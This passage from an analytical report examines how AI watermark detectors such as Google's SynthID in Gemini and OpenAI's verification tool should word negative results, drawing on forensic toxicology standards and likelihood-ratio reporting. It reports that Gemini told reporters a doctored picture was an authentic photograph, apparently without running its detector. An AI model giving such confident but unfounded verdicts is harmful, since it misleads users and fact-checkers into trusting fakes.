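Whether this case counts against Google's wording depends on which SynthID answer was wrong. If the picture carried a Google watermark, the last answer was a false negative, stated with the same certainty as the help page. If it didn't, the first answer was a false alarm and the last one was correct. The Intercept couldn't tell which, because outsiders had no easy way to check for the watermark except by asking Gemini.

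The "authentic photograph" answer is a separate failure, and probably the worst of them for an ordinary user. The chatbot went beyond whether the developer's tools had made the image and wrongly called it authentic. Nothing in the answer suggests that the detector ran. The app's design allows this kind of mistake. When Google launched the feature, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" in its response. A user who gets a reassuring reply may therefore be reading the chatbot's opinion of the picture rather than a detector result.

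The clearest evidence of false negatives comes from the fact-checking site Lead Stories. Schenk reports in *Warning* that in July 2026 the site's staff noticed that Gemini found a watermark in a video in one chat and none in the same video in later chats. Schenk then tested Gemini with files whose origins he knew. He had it generate a picture of a robot and turn it into a short video, and he used a camera to take a photo and a short clip of a person. He uploaded one file to each of four separate chats and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. In each chat he then uploaded a second file of the opposite kind and asked again.

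In all four chats, Gemini repeated its answer about the opening file. When Schenk began with real content, Gemini found no watermark in the AI-made file that followed, and when he began with AI-made content, it found one in the real file. The error also occurred between media types, as when Gemini reported no watermark in a marked video that followed an unmarked image. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a detection tool. Several colleagues reproduced the pattern with other files. On July 16 a Google representative told Lead Stories that a fix had rolled out globally, and the site's own tests appeared to confirm it.

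The laboratory figures did not predict this failure, because the marks were fresh and nobody had cropped or compressed anything to defeat them. Schenk suspected that the fault lay in the link between the detector and the chatbot, which seems likely given the pattern. The help page therefore needs the sensitivity of the whole service, including the software that passes the result to the user. While the bug lasted, a fact-checker who began a chat with a genuine photograph and then checked nine Gemini images could have received ten negatives, and more checks in that chat would have added only false confidence. Schenk advised starting a new chat for each file, and users can now avoid the chatbot altogether by using the standalone detector.

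The Lead Stories bug doesn't easily explain what happened to The Intercept, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files in the same set. There may have been at least two faults.

The case from Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, involves positive results. The charity reported in October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials don't prove the flags wrong, because a poster may not know that a colleague used an AI editing feature. But if the flags were false alarms, they raise the false-positive rate, which hardly affects how much weight a negative result deserves.

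Google's fix for the false alarms could matter more than the false alarms did. If Google raised the detection threshold, the detector will now miss more of Google's own images, and the help page's claim about negative results will be a little less accurate than before.

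## The view that a tool should report no finding and conclude nothing

On its Gemini help page, Google draws a conclusion about a file's origin from a missing watermark. OpenAI reports only that it found nothing. When OpenAI launched its verification page in May 2026, it wrote that if the tool finds no metadata or watermark, it "will not make a definitive conclusion" about whether OpenAI's tools made the image. In its developer guide, OpenAI says to treat "not detected" as "an absence of detected evidence". The result doesn't prove that a person made the content, or that OpenAI's tools didn't.

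### How OpenAI reports a check

A developer who sends an image to OpenAI's API gets back a list with two entries, one for Content Credentials and one for the SynthID watermark. Each entry has its own outcome, and no field combines them. In the guide's sample response, the credentials are "detected" and the watermark is "not detected", a disagreement that a tool would hide if it merged the two.

An audio file gets only one entry because the API checks audio only for a watermark. The API omits the other check instead of returning "not detected" for it. This is a good rule because a search that could never have succeeded has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence, yet a second "not detected" would look like more evidence. Similarly, the API returns an error message, not a negative result, for a file it can't read.

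The rule works for file types but not for a file's history. A picture that ChatGPT made in 2025 never had a SynthID watermark, so searching for one is as futile as searching an audio clip for credentials. The API still returns "not detected" for the watermark, although the picture's Content Credentials, if they survive, can record when it was made.

The credentials entry also gives the manifest's status, which can help when the outcome is "not detected". OpenAI warns developers not to rely on an invalid manifest, but finding one is a reason to ask the sender for the original file, because the file may have changed after signing.

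### The case for stopping there

OpenAI knows which signals it searched for and which of its products add them. It doesn't know the file's history, what other companies mark, or how common AI-made content is among the files a particular user checks. Any conclusion about whether the file was made with AI needs all of this information.

Suppose a photo-sharing site and a fact-checker both get a negative result. On the site, 10% of pictures are AI-made, and the detector covers 60% of those. The fact-checker was 90% sure before the result that her picture was AI-made, and the detector covers 5% of the fakes that reach her. With the illustrative sensitivity and false-positive rate from the earlier tables, the chance that the picture is AI-made is now about 5% for the site and about 90% for the fact-checker. OpenAI sends both the same response, and one sentence of interpretation couldn't be right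 for both.

Answering the developer question takes fewer guesses, but it still requires knowing the tool's sensitivity for files as people upload them. OpenAI would struggle to measure this because it doesn't know which uploads its tools made. According to its help page, it also doesn't store uploads unless the law requires it, so it can't easily go back and study the files the tool missed.

Reporting only the search result also avoids giving forgers a false statement to quote. If someone strips the watermark from a ChatGPT image, "we found no watermark" is still true.

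### How toxicologists report a drug they didn't find

Forensic toxicology laboratories have a similar problem when they test blood, urine and other specimens for drugs and poisons. They find only the substances they look for, and only above a certain concentration.

A sample report from Warde Lab (2026), in Michigan, shows how a laboratory can report a negative result. The laboratory tests urine for traces of synthetic cannabinoids. For one breakdown product of the drug MDMB-4en-PINACA, the report lists "None Detected" and a reporting limit of 0.10 nanograms per milliliter, so a reader knows which substance the laboratory tested for and the lowest concentration it would have reported. This result doesn't rule out a different synthetic cannabinoid, just as OpenAI's result doesn't rule out a different company's model.

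The governing US document is the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Report Content in Forensic Toxicology* (ANSI/ASB 053, 2020). Every result must come with the name or class of the substance, the specimen, the technique, and the reporting limit or limit of detection. The report itself must clearly state which substances or classes the laboratory tested for and did not find, but the limits can be in an appendix or elsewhere the customer can reach. Laboratories must keep a list of the substances they cover and update it on a defined schedule. If a specimen was in poor condition or too small for some tests, the report must note that.

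The standard also forbids the word "negative" unless legislation requires it. It doesn't explain why, but readers can easily take "negative" as a fact about the person, while "not detected" is clearly about the test.

In December 2025 OSAC (2025), which coordinates US forensic standards, announced a proposal to withdraw Standard 053 and move its content into a new edition of Standard 037. In April 2026 that edition still had a placeholder number on *ASB Standard 037 Standard for Reports and Testimony in Forensic Toxicology*, a catalogue page from NIST, the US standards institute, so the 2020 rules may still be current.

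The draft of the new edition, the AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Reports and Testimony in Forensic Toxicology* (2025), keeps the ban on "negative" and requires more disclosure. For tests that only report whether a drug is present, the laboratory must give its rates of false results or state that they are unavailable. The report can link to the limits of detection, but the reader must be able to open the link immediately. The report, an annex or a linked document must list each drug or drug class that the laboratory tested for and didn't detect.

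A detector's limit of detection is a concentration, so "none detected" roughly means "less than this much". The comparison with a watermark check is weaker because a negative check sets no such upper limit, and because whether the check finds the mark depends on what people did to the file, which the tool can't see. The closest equivalent is therefore a set of detection rates for files in different conditions.

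The other difference is that toxicologists have a separate standard for the scope and sensitivity of blood tests in death investigations, in addition to disclosing what they tested. The standard is ANSI/ASB 119, and NAME (2025), the US association of medical examiners, has summarized it for its members. If disclosure were the only requirement, a developer could run a very narrow search and comply by describing it accurately.

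### What a scope statement for a detector would contain

OpenAI has already published most of what a toxicology-style statement would need, but on several different pages. Put together, it looks like this:

| Item | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | OpenAI's Content Credentials; SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark |
| Products | ChatGPT, Codex and the API, except for a few older models; varies on Microsoft's Azure | ChatGPT and the API; varies on Azure |
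| Dates | Credentials from 2024; watermark from May 2026 | From July 2026 |
| Files accepted by the API | PNG, JPEG, WebP and GIF, up to 50 MiB | MP3, Opus, AAC, FLAC, WAV and PCM, up to 50 MiB and 60 seconds |
| Sensitivity | No rate in OpenAI's guide or help page | No rate; clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally work best |

The last row is the main gap. The nearest figures for images come from Google's own test of the variant it offers to partners. OpenAI's published rates for text vary widely with length, language and editing, so a single number would not be enough. Under the draft toxicology standard, a laboratory with no error rates would have to say so in its report. OpenAI could include a similar one-line statement for images and audio.

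A statement for an image doesn't have to be long:

> We found no OpenAI Content Credentials and no OpenAI SynthID watermark in this image. We can recognize images from ChatGPT, Codex and the OpenAI API, but not those from some older models. Images made before May 2026 have no SynthID watermark. Screenshots remove Content Credentials, and heavy cropping can destroy the watermark. We have not published how often we miss a watermark. We do not check whether another company's AI made the image.

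The tool could also adapt the statement to the file. It can measure the length of an audio clip, so it could warn that a four-second clip is probably too short, just as a toxicology report must note when a specimen was too small. At present, the tool can report a plain "not detected" for that clip.

Generating the statement with the same software that runs the check would also keep it accurate. OpenAI's help page currently lists PDFs among the files its API can check, while its developer guide covers only images and audio. The inconsistency is small, but a user with a negative result needs to know exactly what the tool looked for.

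### Where the caveats are now

OpenAI's *Content Provenance Checks*, the API's technical reference, explains under each outcome field that when nothing is detected, OpenAI's tools could still have made the file, for instance if the watermark was damaged, and so could another company's model. Programmers read these descriptions while writing their software, but the response the software receives contains only "detected" or "not detected" and a few other fields, with no link to the caveats. If a newsroom builds the check into its own system, the programmer decides whether the editor ever sees the caveats.

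OpenAI explains less on its public verification page than in its documentation. In the page's introduction, it says the tool will report Content Credentials, a SynthID watermark, or "no supported signal", and that the tool finds a signal only if OpenAI's tools processed the content "and a supported signal remains". A careful reader could infer from those last words that signals can disappear. In the introduction, OpenAI doesn't list the ways this happens or warn that a file without a signal may come from another company's AI.

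Unlike the API, the public page's result screen seems to give an overall answer when it finds something. OpenAI's May announcement pictures a positive result, which confirms that OpenAI's tools generated the image and gives the signals as the basis. iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images* supports this. One of the reviewer's two ChatGPT pictures had a watermark but no Content Credentials, and the page still attributed it to OpenAI while reporting the credentials as not detected.

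The reviewer also uploaded a picture made with Gemini. The page couldn't confirm its origin, consistent with OpenAI's policy. The review doesn't quote the message, so it's unclear whether the warnings about other companies' AI and lost watermarks appear beside it. Although the reviewer knew the picture's source, he wrote that the result "seemed surprising" until he considered what the tool was for.

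Google's public detector at SynthID.com shows that a caveat can fit on the screen, and it uses softer wording than the Gemini help page. For *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) uploaded a picture made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. In three sentences, the site replied that it had not detected SynthID, that it was "unlikely" that a SynthID partner's AI had made the picture, and that the picture could come from a company outside the partnership or from a time before a partner adopted the watermark. The reply did not mention damaged or removed watermarks, though "unlikely" leaves some room for them.

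OpenAI also teaches the caveats separately, in OpenAI Academy's *Spot The Fake* (2026), a training video for journalists that covers why "no signal found" doesn't prove that an image is real. Members of the public are unlikely to turn to a video after getting a result. The video's page showed 171 views, though that count may date from soon after its release in July.

### What the reader has to supply

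Most people who upload a picture want to know whether AI made it or whether it is real, rather than what its metadata contains. OpenAI's announcement presents the tool as a way to help people answer "Was this generated with AI?" A user who asks that and gets "not detected" has to interpret the result alone, and the easiest inference is that the answer is no. Novak expects many people to make that inference. Experiments would be needed to measure how many do, but users can still draw a conclusion when the tool gives none.

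OpenAI seems to be aware of this for text. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. The company offers its text detector only to approved institutions, including some that study how people understand provenance results. OpenAI would have less reason to keep the detector from the public if caveats in the documentation were enough protection. Text and images aren't identical cases, though, because a false alarm about a student's essay can do more direct harm than one about a picture.

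A negative result can be strong evidence that the developer's tools did not make an image, and "conclude nothing" discards that evidence. For example, a reporter might have a picture of a rally that happened yesterday. The picture can't predate OpenAI's watermarks, which rules out one of the main reasons for a missed detection. If the decoder finds 98% of marks and a tenth of OpenAI's images come out unmarked, through Azure or an older model, a negative result would still cut the chance that OpenAI's tools made the picture from 50% to about 11%. The help page lists possible explanations without indicating which are common, so a remote possibility looks as serious as a likely one.

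According to the draft toxicology standard, a result in which the laboratory detected no drug "can also be informative", and toxicologists who give opinions must address what the absence of a drug means. An analytical report covers the tests, and the toxicologist can write a separate opinion report that takes the case history into account and states its assumptions, limitations and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI has adopted something close to the analytical report, but nobody writes the corresponding opinion report.

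Defenders of OpenAI's approach can fairly reply that the opinion should come from someone who knows the case, such as the reporter or her editor. A company that announces whether its own product made a damaging fake has a conflict of interest that an opinion report must disclose. But the reporter can't form a sound opinion without the sensitivity figure, which only OpenAI is well placed to provide. OpenAI could publish the percentage of pictures in which the tool would find the watermark if ChatGPT made them after May 2026 and nobody did more than resize and compress them. That would require no guess about where the reporter's picture came from, and she could supply what she knows about its date and handling.

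## The view that a tool should state how strong the evidence is

Forensic scientists often have to state how strong their evidence is, which OpenAI leaves the reader to judge. A laboratory that looks for glass on a suspect's jacket usually reports how far the result supports the prosecution's account over the defense's, even when it finds no glass. A provenance detector that worked this way would show, next to "not detected", how much more probable that result is under one explanation than under another.

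### How forensic scientists report strength

This practice is called evaluative reporting. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set out rules for it in the *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). The expert takes two hypotheses that can't both be true, usually one from each side of the case, and gives the likelihood ratio of her finding. She may not state how probable either hypothesis is, because that depends on the rest of the evidence, which is for the court to weigh.

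The same applies to an empty search, since ENFSI counts "no result" as a finding. In ENFSI's example of how bare facts can mislead, an expert truthfully reports finding two rare fibers on a victim that can't be told apart from fibers from the suspect's jacket. If the alleged struggle should have left many fibers, those two may be poor evidence that it happened, but the court can't know that unless the expert explains what she expected to find.

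ENFSI built its guideline on a 2009 standard from the Association of Forensic Science Providers, which covers the UK and Ireland. Newer documents follow the same logic. ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), an international standard on interpretation for all forensic disciplines, covers opinions based on statistical models as well as those based on human judgment. In the US, SWGDAM (2025), a working group that advises the FBI on DNA testing, updated its guidelines for reporting likelihood ratios. The newest document is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales.

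The Regulator treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but doesn't necessarily treat "None of the material was present" as one. OpenAI's "not detected" is a statement of the first kind. However, the Regulator also tells experts not to issue a purely factual report if the reader would have to draw an inference to use it. Someone who uploads a picture to learn whether AI made it has to draw such an inference, so OpenAI's result alone isn't enough under this rule.

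Before a test, experts also list the possible findings and assign each a probability under both hypotheses. If the ratio of the two probabilities would be close to 1 for every finding, they tell the client that the test probably won't help. A detector could show these ratios before anyone uploads a file. With the illustrative figures from earlier (30% coverage, 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%), a detection would be about 270 times as probable if AI made the file than if it didn't, while a negative result would be only about 1.4 times as probable if no AI was used. The check would still be worth running, mainly because it might produce a detection.

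### The verbal scale

Many laboratories translate the ratio into words with a verbal scale, a fixed set of phrases that stand for ranges of ratios. If the ratio is below 1, the expert swaps the two hypotheses and inverts the ratio, so that 0.1 in favor of one becomes 10 in favor of the other. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016) proposed a scale for their institute in Lausanne after discussing it with examiners of DNA, fingerprints, documents and shoe marks. The table compares their scale with three others.

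| Ratio | ENFSI | Marquis and colleagues | SWGDAM (DNA only) | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support either way | Null | Uninformative | Does not assist (about 1 to 3) |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Weak or limited (anything above 1) | Limited support | Slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
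| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Extremely strong | Strong | No phrase |
| Above 1 million | Extremely strong | Extremely strong | Very strong | No phrase |

The wording for the same strength of evidence can differ considerably between scales. At the 99.72% sensitivity from Google's severe-edit test, a negative result would be about 360 times more probable if Google's tools had not made the picture than if they had. That is "moderately strong" support on ENFSI's scale, "strong" on the Lausanne scale and "moderate" on SWGDAM's.

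### Reading the ratio as odds

Suppose a tool reports that its result is ten times more probable if OpenAI did not make the picture. This means the odds are ten to one against OpenAI only if they were even before the check, though many readers will draw that conclusion regardless. Someone who was 90% sure that the picture came from ChatGPT should still be about 47% sure afterwards.

Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. The error can be large. In an example from *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies*, police have a database of 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired a bullet, and the comparison with one gun gives a ratio of 10,000. The odds that this gun fired the bullet are still only about 1 to 10.

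The Regulator therefore gives experts a standard paragraph to include, which explains that one hypothesis isn't necessarily more likely to be true than the other just because the findings are more probable under it. Marquis and colleagues suggest a table that applies the ratio to several prior probabilities. For example, a ratio of 10 in favor of a forged signature would raise a court's estimate of the chance of forgery from 10% to about 50%, or from 50% to about 90%.

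The fallacy may also explain the weak evidence effect, the tendency to take weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to "a study of the perception of verbal expressions"*, suggest that a reader who sees "weak support" for a hypothesis first takes the hypothesis to be improbable. The reader then infers that the rival hypothesis is probable, and concludes that the evidence strongly supports it. A detector that reported "weak support" for the absence of AI could therefore lead some people to think that AI probably made the file, even though the evidence slightly favors the absence of AI.

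SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited" partly for this reason, though it doubts that a new word is enough. It suggests adding a statement that limited support for one hypothesis does not imply more support for the other. Marquis and colleagues prefer two sentences, one stating which hypothesis the findings support and the other stating how strongly they support it.

### Four draft reports

The drafts below use the same illustrative figures and are for an imaginary developer whose tools mark everything they make. The first draft answers the developer question in numbers, and the second answers it in words.

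> We found no watermark of ours in this file. We would find none in about 10 of every 100 files our tools made, and in about 999 of every 1,000 files they did not make. This result is therefore about 10 times as likely if our tools did not make the file as if they did.

> Our result supports the view that our tools did not make this file over the view that they did. This support is weak or limited, close to moderate. It does not mean that our tools probably made the file.

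The other two answer the AI question.

> We did not find our watermark in this file. Assuming 30% of AI-made files like this one carry it, we would find no watermark in about 73% of AI-made files and about 99.9% of files made without AI. This result is therefore about 1.4 times as likely if the file was made without AI as if it was made with AI.

> Our result is about equally probable whether or not AI made this file. It does little to help you decide between the two.

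All four drafts describe the same search of the same file. The search gives nearly tenfold support on the developer question and almost none on the AI question. Each draft would also need the Regulator's warning against reading the ratio as odds.

The two verbal reports differ only because the second uses the kind of phrase the Regulator recommends for ratios between about 1 and 3. On the Lausanne scale, any ratio from just above 1 up to 10 is "weak or limited", so both questions would get the same description even though one ratio is seven times the other. ENFSI's table has no row between 1 and 2.

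"Weak" also seems a poor description of a result that lowers a 50% chance to 9%, and the verbal scales may be part of the problem. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) reports that the ratios measured for facial comparison are modest compared with the phrases in published scales. It suggests that DNA evidence, which can produce enormous ratios, has influenced where the boundaries in those scales fall. Elsewhere in statistics, a ratio between 30 and 100 can count as very strong evidence.

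A negative result can hardly be more than "weak" evidence that a file was made without AI. When false alarms are rare, the likelihood ratio in favor of "no AI" is about 1 divided by the share of AI-made files that the tool misses. For the ratio to reach 2, the bottom of ENFSI's weak range, the tool must flag half of all AI-made files among those being checked, including files made with other companies' AI. For it to reach 10, the top of that range, the tool must flag 90%.

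Under the Regulator's rules, an expert gives ratios below 10 to one significant figure, so a ratio of 1.4 is reported as 1, meaning the evidence supports neither side. SWGDAM opposes any "inconclusive zone" around 1, because even limited support may help a defendant. SWGDAM's position seems better for detectors, because small ratios can add up. If two tools each cover a different 30% of AI-made files, rounding would make each negative result look uninformative. Together, the two results are about 2.2 times as probable if no AI made the file as if one did.

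Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.9, which is slightly too low. Multiplying works only if the two results are independent, and here they aren't, because a file that carries one company's mark is assumed not to carry the other's. The Regulator warns experts to check for this before combining findings.

A tool could also calculate the ratio from the detector's score instead of from "not detected". Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, criticize methods that apply a threshold before measuring strength for discarding information and creating a "cliff edge" at the threshold. A picture that scores just below the threshold gets the same "not detected" as one that scores near zero, although the higher score may be equally common among marked and unmarked pictures, which would make its ratio 1. However, a detailed score helps forgers, who could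 watch it fall as they edited a file.

### Numbers, words and flat conclusions

Forensic scientists who favor numbers argue that they are necessary because you can't multiply prior odds by a word like "moderate". Marquis and colleagues add that assigning a number forces experts to examine their own reasoning, and that verbal scales would be unnecessary if everyone understood ratios as well as they understand kilograms. They keep the verbal scales because most people don't understand ratios that well. Many examiners are also reluctant to give a number without data, since it suggests a precision they don't have. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how common certain features were and were wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

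The standards reach different compromises. ENFSI allows words, provided that the report indicates the ratio's order of magnitude. SWGDAM requires the number and makes the words optional. The Regulator calls for a figure if the data are good, an order of magnitude if they are limited, and a phrase if the expert is relying only on experience. An expert who combines these sources uses the format for the least precise one.

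That last rule suits a detector well. The developer can measure sensitivity by testing files it has marked itself, so a number is reasonable for the developer question. For the AI question, it must combine that measurement with a less precise guess about coverage, so the "1.4 times" in the third draft looks more exact than it should, even with its assumption stated.

A tool that describes the strength of evidence in words also has to define them. Berger and Stoel criticized a study that tested how people understood verbal phrases without telling them what ranges the phrases stood for. In their view, a published scale with numbers settles the intended meaning, at least formally. Marquis and colleagues agree that words shouldn't appear alone, but they disagree with the 2009 standard's requirement to print the whole scale in a report. They argue that readers might compare the result with the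 top of the scale and dismiss it, even though a ratio of 10 can settle a case that was already close. For a detector, printing the scale still seems better, because most users will never have seen one.

Another way to avoid the problem is to state a conclusion instead of a ratio. Google does this on its help page, which says that an image without a watermark "wasn't created or edited by Google AI". *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* calls such categorical conclusions logically flawed, because they amount to assigning a hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1. The finding can't justify that without a prior.

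Standards bodies allow some exclusions. The Regulator permits a categorical opinion when, in the expert's judgment, the finding would be impossible under any other explanation. Google's wording doesn't meet that test because watermarks can be lost. SWGDAM is more lenient and lets a DNA laboratory report an exclusion if the ratio is below a published threshold of at most 1/100. A detector would need a sensitivity of about 99% to meet that standard. The 99.72% from Google's severe-edit test would qualify, but the 98.06% from its harshest combinations of edits would not.

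### Whose ratio is it?

The most basic objection is that experts shouldn't give other people a likelihood ratio to use. Two statisticians at NIST, Lund and Iyer, make this objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). Bayes' theorem describes how one person should update their own beliefs, using their own prior and their own ratio. It doesn't support a juror multiplying her prior odds by an expert's ratio, because that mixes two people's judgments.

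The two people's ratios can differ greatly because a ratio depends on modeling choices. Lund and Iyer used a textbook example that compares glass from a broken window with fragments from a suspect. Three versions of the textbook's model, which differed only in how much they smoothed the same data, gave ratios of 196, 184 and 72. Lund and Iyer want experts to show the range that reasonable models produce.

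Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) replied in a commentary on the article that the likelihood ratio is the only logical measure of a finding's value. Their argument, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, assumes that the value depends only on the finding's probabilities under the two hypotheses, for example 0.1 and 0.999. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as a coin that landed heads, halves both probabilities, to 0.05 and 0.4995. The coin can't have changed the value of the evidence, so the value must depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which stays the same when both shrink in proportion.

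Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answered that they had never disputed this. They said the formula shows how a person should weigh evidence, but doesn't show that she should adopt someone else's weighing. Other critics had called their objection a straw man because, they said, everyone agrees that jurors need their own ratios. Lund and Iyer replied that many textbooks print the formula, tell the expert to supply the ratio and never mention that the juror has to form one. They recommend giving people data on how the method performs in cases where the answer is known. A juror who knows nothing about how a laboratory compares glass can still understand that its examiners made no mistakes in 100 blind tests.

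Lund and Iyer's point matters much less for the developer question than for the AI question. The developer question depends mainly on sensitivity, which the developer can measure, so two sensible people with the same test results would probably reach similar likelihood ratios. They could still disagree about how heavily someone had edited the file.

For the AI question, the likelihood ratio depends partly on the reader's prior beliefs. Lund and Iyer show that when a hypothesis includes several scenarios, the probability of the finding is an average over them, weighted by how plausible the decision maker considers each one. The earlier calculation averages over marked and unmarked AI in this way, and coverage sets the weights. A fact-checker who suspects an unmarked model should use a lower figure for coverage than a teacher whose students all use ChatGPT. A developer that publishes a single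 ratio chooses the coverage figure for both readers.

Performance data alone don't solve this problem either. *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings* (2024) points out that error rates summarize many past tests, while a decision-maker needs to know about one case. The fact-checker can learn from a sensitivity figure how well the tool detects marked files, but she still has to decide how likely it was that her file had a mark.

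### What to report when coverage is unknown

Under ENFSI's rules, an expert who can't assign a likelihood ratio can't evaluate the finding and should say so. A developer that doesn't know its coverage could therefore report a ratio for whether its own AI produced the content and leave out the question of whether any AI did.

But ENFSI also warns against replacing the disputed question with an easier one because the data are better. In its example, a man is accused of a sexual assault, and the laboratory finds the victim's DNA on his hands. He says it got there through ordinary social contact. The expert has no data on how much DNA such contact leaves, so she reports only that the DNA is very probably the victim's, which nobody disputes. A reader could mistake the huge ratio she reports for strong evidence of the assault. A detector that reports "10 times more probable" about whether one developer's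 AI made the content creates a similar risk, because a user who asked whether any AI made it may apply the figure to that question.

The report should therefore name the AI question and state that the tool can't evaluate it. ENFSI also advises experts to test how the ratio changes under different assumptions, which gives the tool something useful to add:

> We cannot say how strongly this result bears on whether AI made the file, because we do not know what share of AI-made files like this one carry our watermark. If 5% do, the result is about equally probable whether or not AI made the file. If 60% do, it is about twice as probable for a file made without AI.

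Even without an estimate of coverage, the support for "no AI" can never exceed the support for "not our AI", so for the imaginary tool it lies between 1 and 10. A better decoder widens this range. At a sensitivity of 98%, the upper limit is about 50, and a tool that displayed "between 1 and 50 times" would probably leave users more confused than before.

Organizations that check many files can estimate the ratio from their own records, without knowing coverage or sensitivity separately. According to *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, you can calculate a ratio for any reported outcome by dividing how often it occurs under one hypothesis by how often it occurs under the other. Suppose a newsroom's tool returned a negative result for 38 of 40 pictures that later proved to be AI-made, and for all 60 that proved to be real photographs. Dividing 38/40 by 60/60 gives a ratio of 0.95,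 so a negative result from that tool should hardly change the newsroom's opinion of whether the next picture is AI-made. The tool may be even less informative than this ratio suggests, because the records leave out fakes that nobody exposed, which are probably less likely to carry a watermark.

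## The view that wording cannot make a partial detector safe

A fourth view holds that no phrasing of a negative result can solve the problem, whether it is Google's flat denial, OpenAI's bare finding or the forensic scientists' ratio. Once some AI content carries a mark, people trust unmarked content more, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The unmarked content includes many of the fakes made to deceive. If the effect is strong, a detector that covers only part of AI output could do harm even if its result screen is honest. The remedies are then to change what the tool shows, who can use it, or when it comes out.

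### How partial marking could backfire

An early version of the argument appears in *The False Positives of AI Watermarking* (2023), a short post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. It considers a law that would put a bright red border around every AI-generated image, an idea it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's Senate testimony. Under such a law, a real photo could end up with a border (a Type I error, or false alarm), or an AI image could circulate without one (a Type II error, or miss). Despite its title, the post focuses mainly on misses, because people may put more trust in a deepfake that has no border.

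The foundation thought borders could perhaps work if one company controlled the technology, people could easily trace shared images to their source, and real photos vastly outnumbered AI ones. Control by one company would mean coverage close to 1, and plentiful real photos would mean a low prior probability that an image is AI-generated. But in 2023 the foundation considered the technology largely open-source and expected AI images to outnumber real photos soon.

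The post doesn't discuss wording, and a missing border has no text to reword. A detector does have a result screen, but only the person who runs the check sees its caveats. She might then forward the picture to her family with just the message "I checked, it's not AI".

How much extra trust would it take for a detector to do more harm than good? Suppose a woman looks at 1,000 AI-made fakes and, without any tool, believes 400 of them. She then checks them all with a detector that has the illustrative 30% coverage and 90% sensitivity. It flags 270, which she stops believing, and 730 come back negative. If she still believes 40% of those, only 292 fakes deceive her. The detector leaves her worse off only if she now believes more than 400 of the 730, or about 55%. In general, if she starts out believing a share b of fakes, the break-even share is

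b / (1 − cs)

At 5% coverage, the detector flags only 45 fakes and the break-even share is 41.9%. A rise of two percentage points in her trust would then cancel the tool's benefit.

So a good caveat could work at 30% coverage, where it only has to keep her trust from rising by 15 points. At 5% coverage, which may be more realistic for fakes whose makers chose the generator, it would have to prevent almost any rise. Negative results may also lead her to believe more real photos, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

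### Marking real photos instead

The foundation's own remedy was to mark real photos rather than fakes. Digital cameras would add proof that a picture is real, and people would disregard salacious pictures without it. The foundation judged this cheaper and easier to enforce.

The digital rights group EFF also finds marking authentic photos more workable than marking AI images, because publishers want to keep a mark that supports their pictures. But EFF points out that most cameras will never add one, so its absence can't prove that a photo is fake. Treating it as proof would harm honest people with ordinary cameras. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), gives the example of citizens who film human rights abuses without any provenance tools.

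Three years after the think tank's post, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026), an opinion essay in TIME, warned that these tools may leave people worse off by creating false confidence in content "marked as genuine". The foundation had described a danger from content with no mark, whereas this one comes from marked content and applies to the foundation's own remedy. Young and colleagues describe how an attacker could create this false confidence by stripping the signals from an AI image, signing it with a certificate stolen from someone's device, and adding a claim that a camera took it.

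Ziv's warning applies to a negative result only if someone treats that result as a mark of authenticity. Gemini came close to doing so when it told The Intercept's reporters that a doctored picture was authentic.

### Showing only what the tool finds

Young and colleagues recommend considering public tools that show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators. This is stricter than reporting the signals a tool finds and otherwise staying silent. They examined 60 combinations of results from three checks: Content Credentials, a watermark, and a fingerprint that compares the picture with a database. Only 20 justify high confidence. In all of these, valid credentials match the exact file, whether they are still attached or a watermark leads to a stored copy.

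A detection is much stronger evidence about whether AI was used than a negative result, so hiding negative results loses little information on that point. It also removes an official-looking "not detected" result that a forger could screenshot. Young and colleagues warn that people trust a detector more the better it performs, so its rare false negatives may do the most damage. They wrote this about detectors that look for traces of AI generation, but it applies equally to a watermark check that is right 98% of the time.

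Young and colleagues base their advice on current conditions. They expect people to grow more skeptical of files without credentials as credentials spread, and they suggest that tools might then also show that provenance "cannot be asserted". Even now, they want verification sites to explain when they can't reach a firm result, which brings back some of the wording.

Platform labels already work this way. A social network labels a post when it finds a signal and otherwise shows nothing. People can draw conclusions from a missing label, which is what the label experiments test. They know even less than someone who reads "not detected", because they can't tell whether the platform checked the file, lost its metadata during the upload or never looked.

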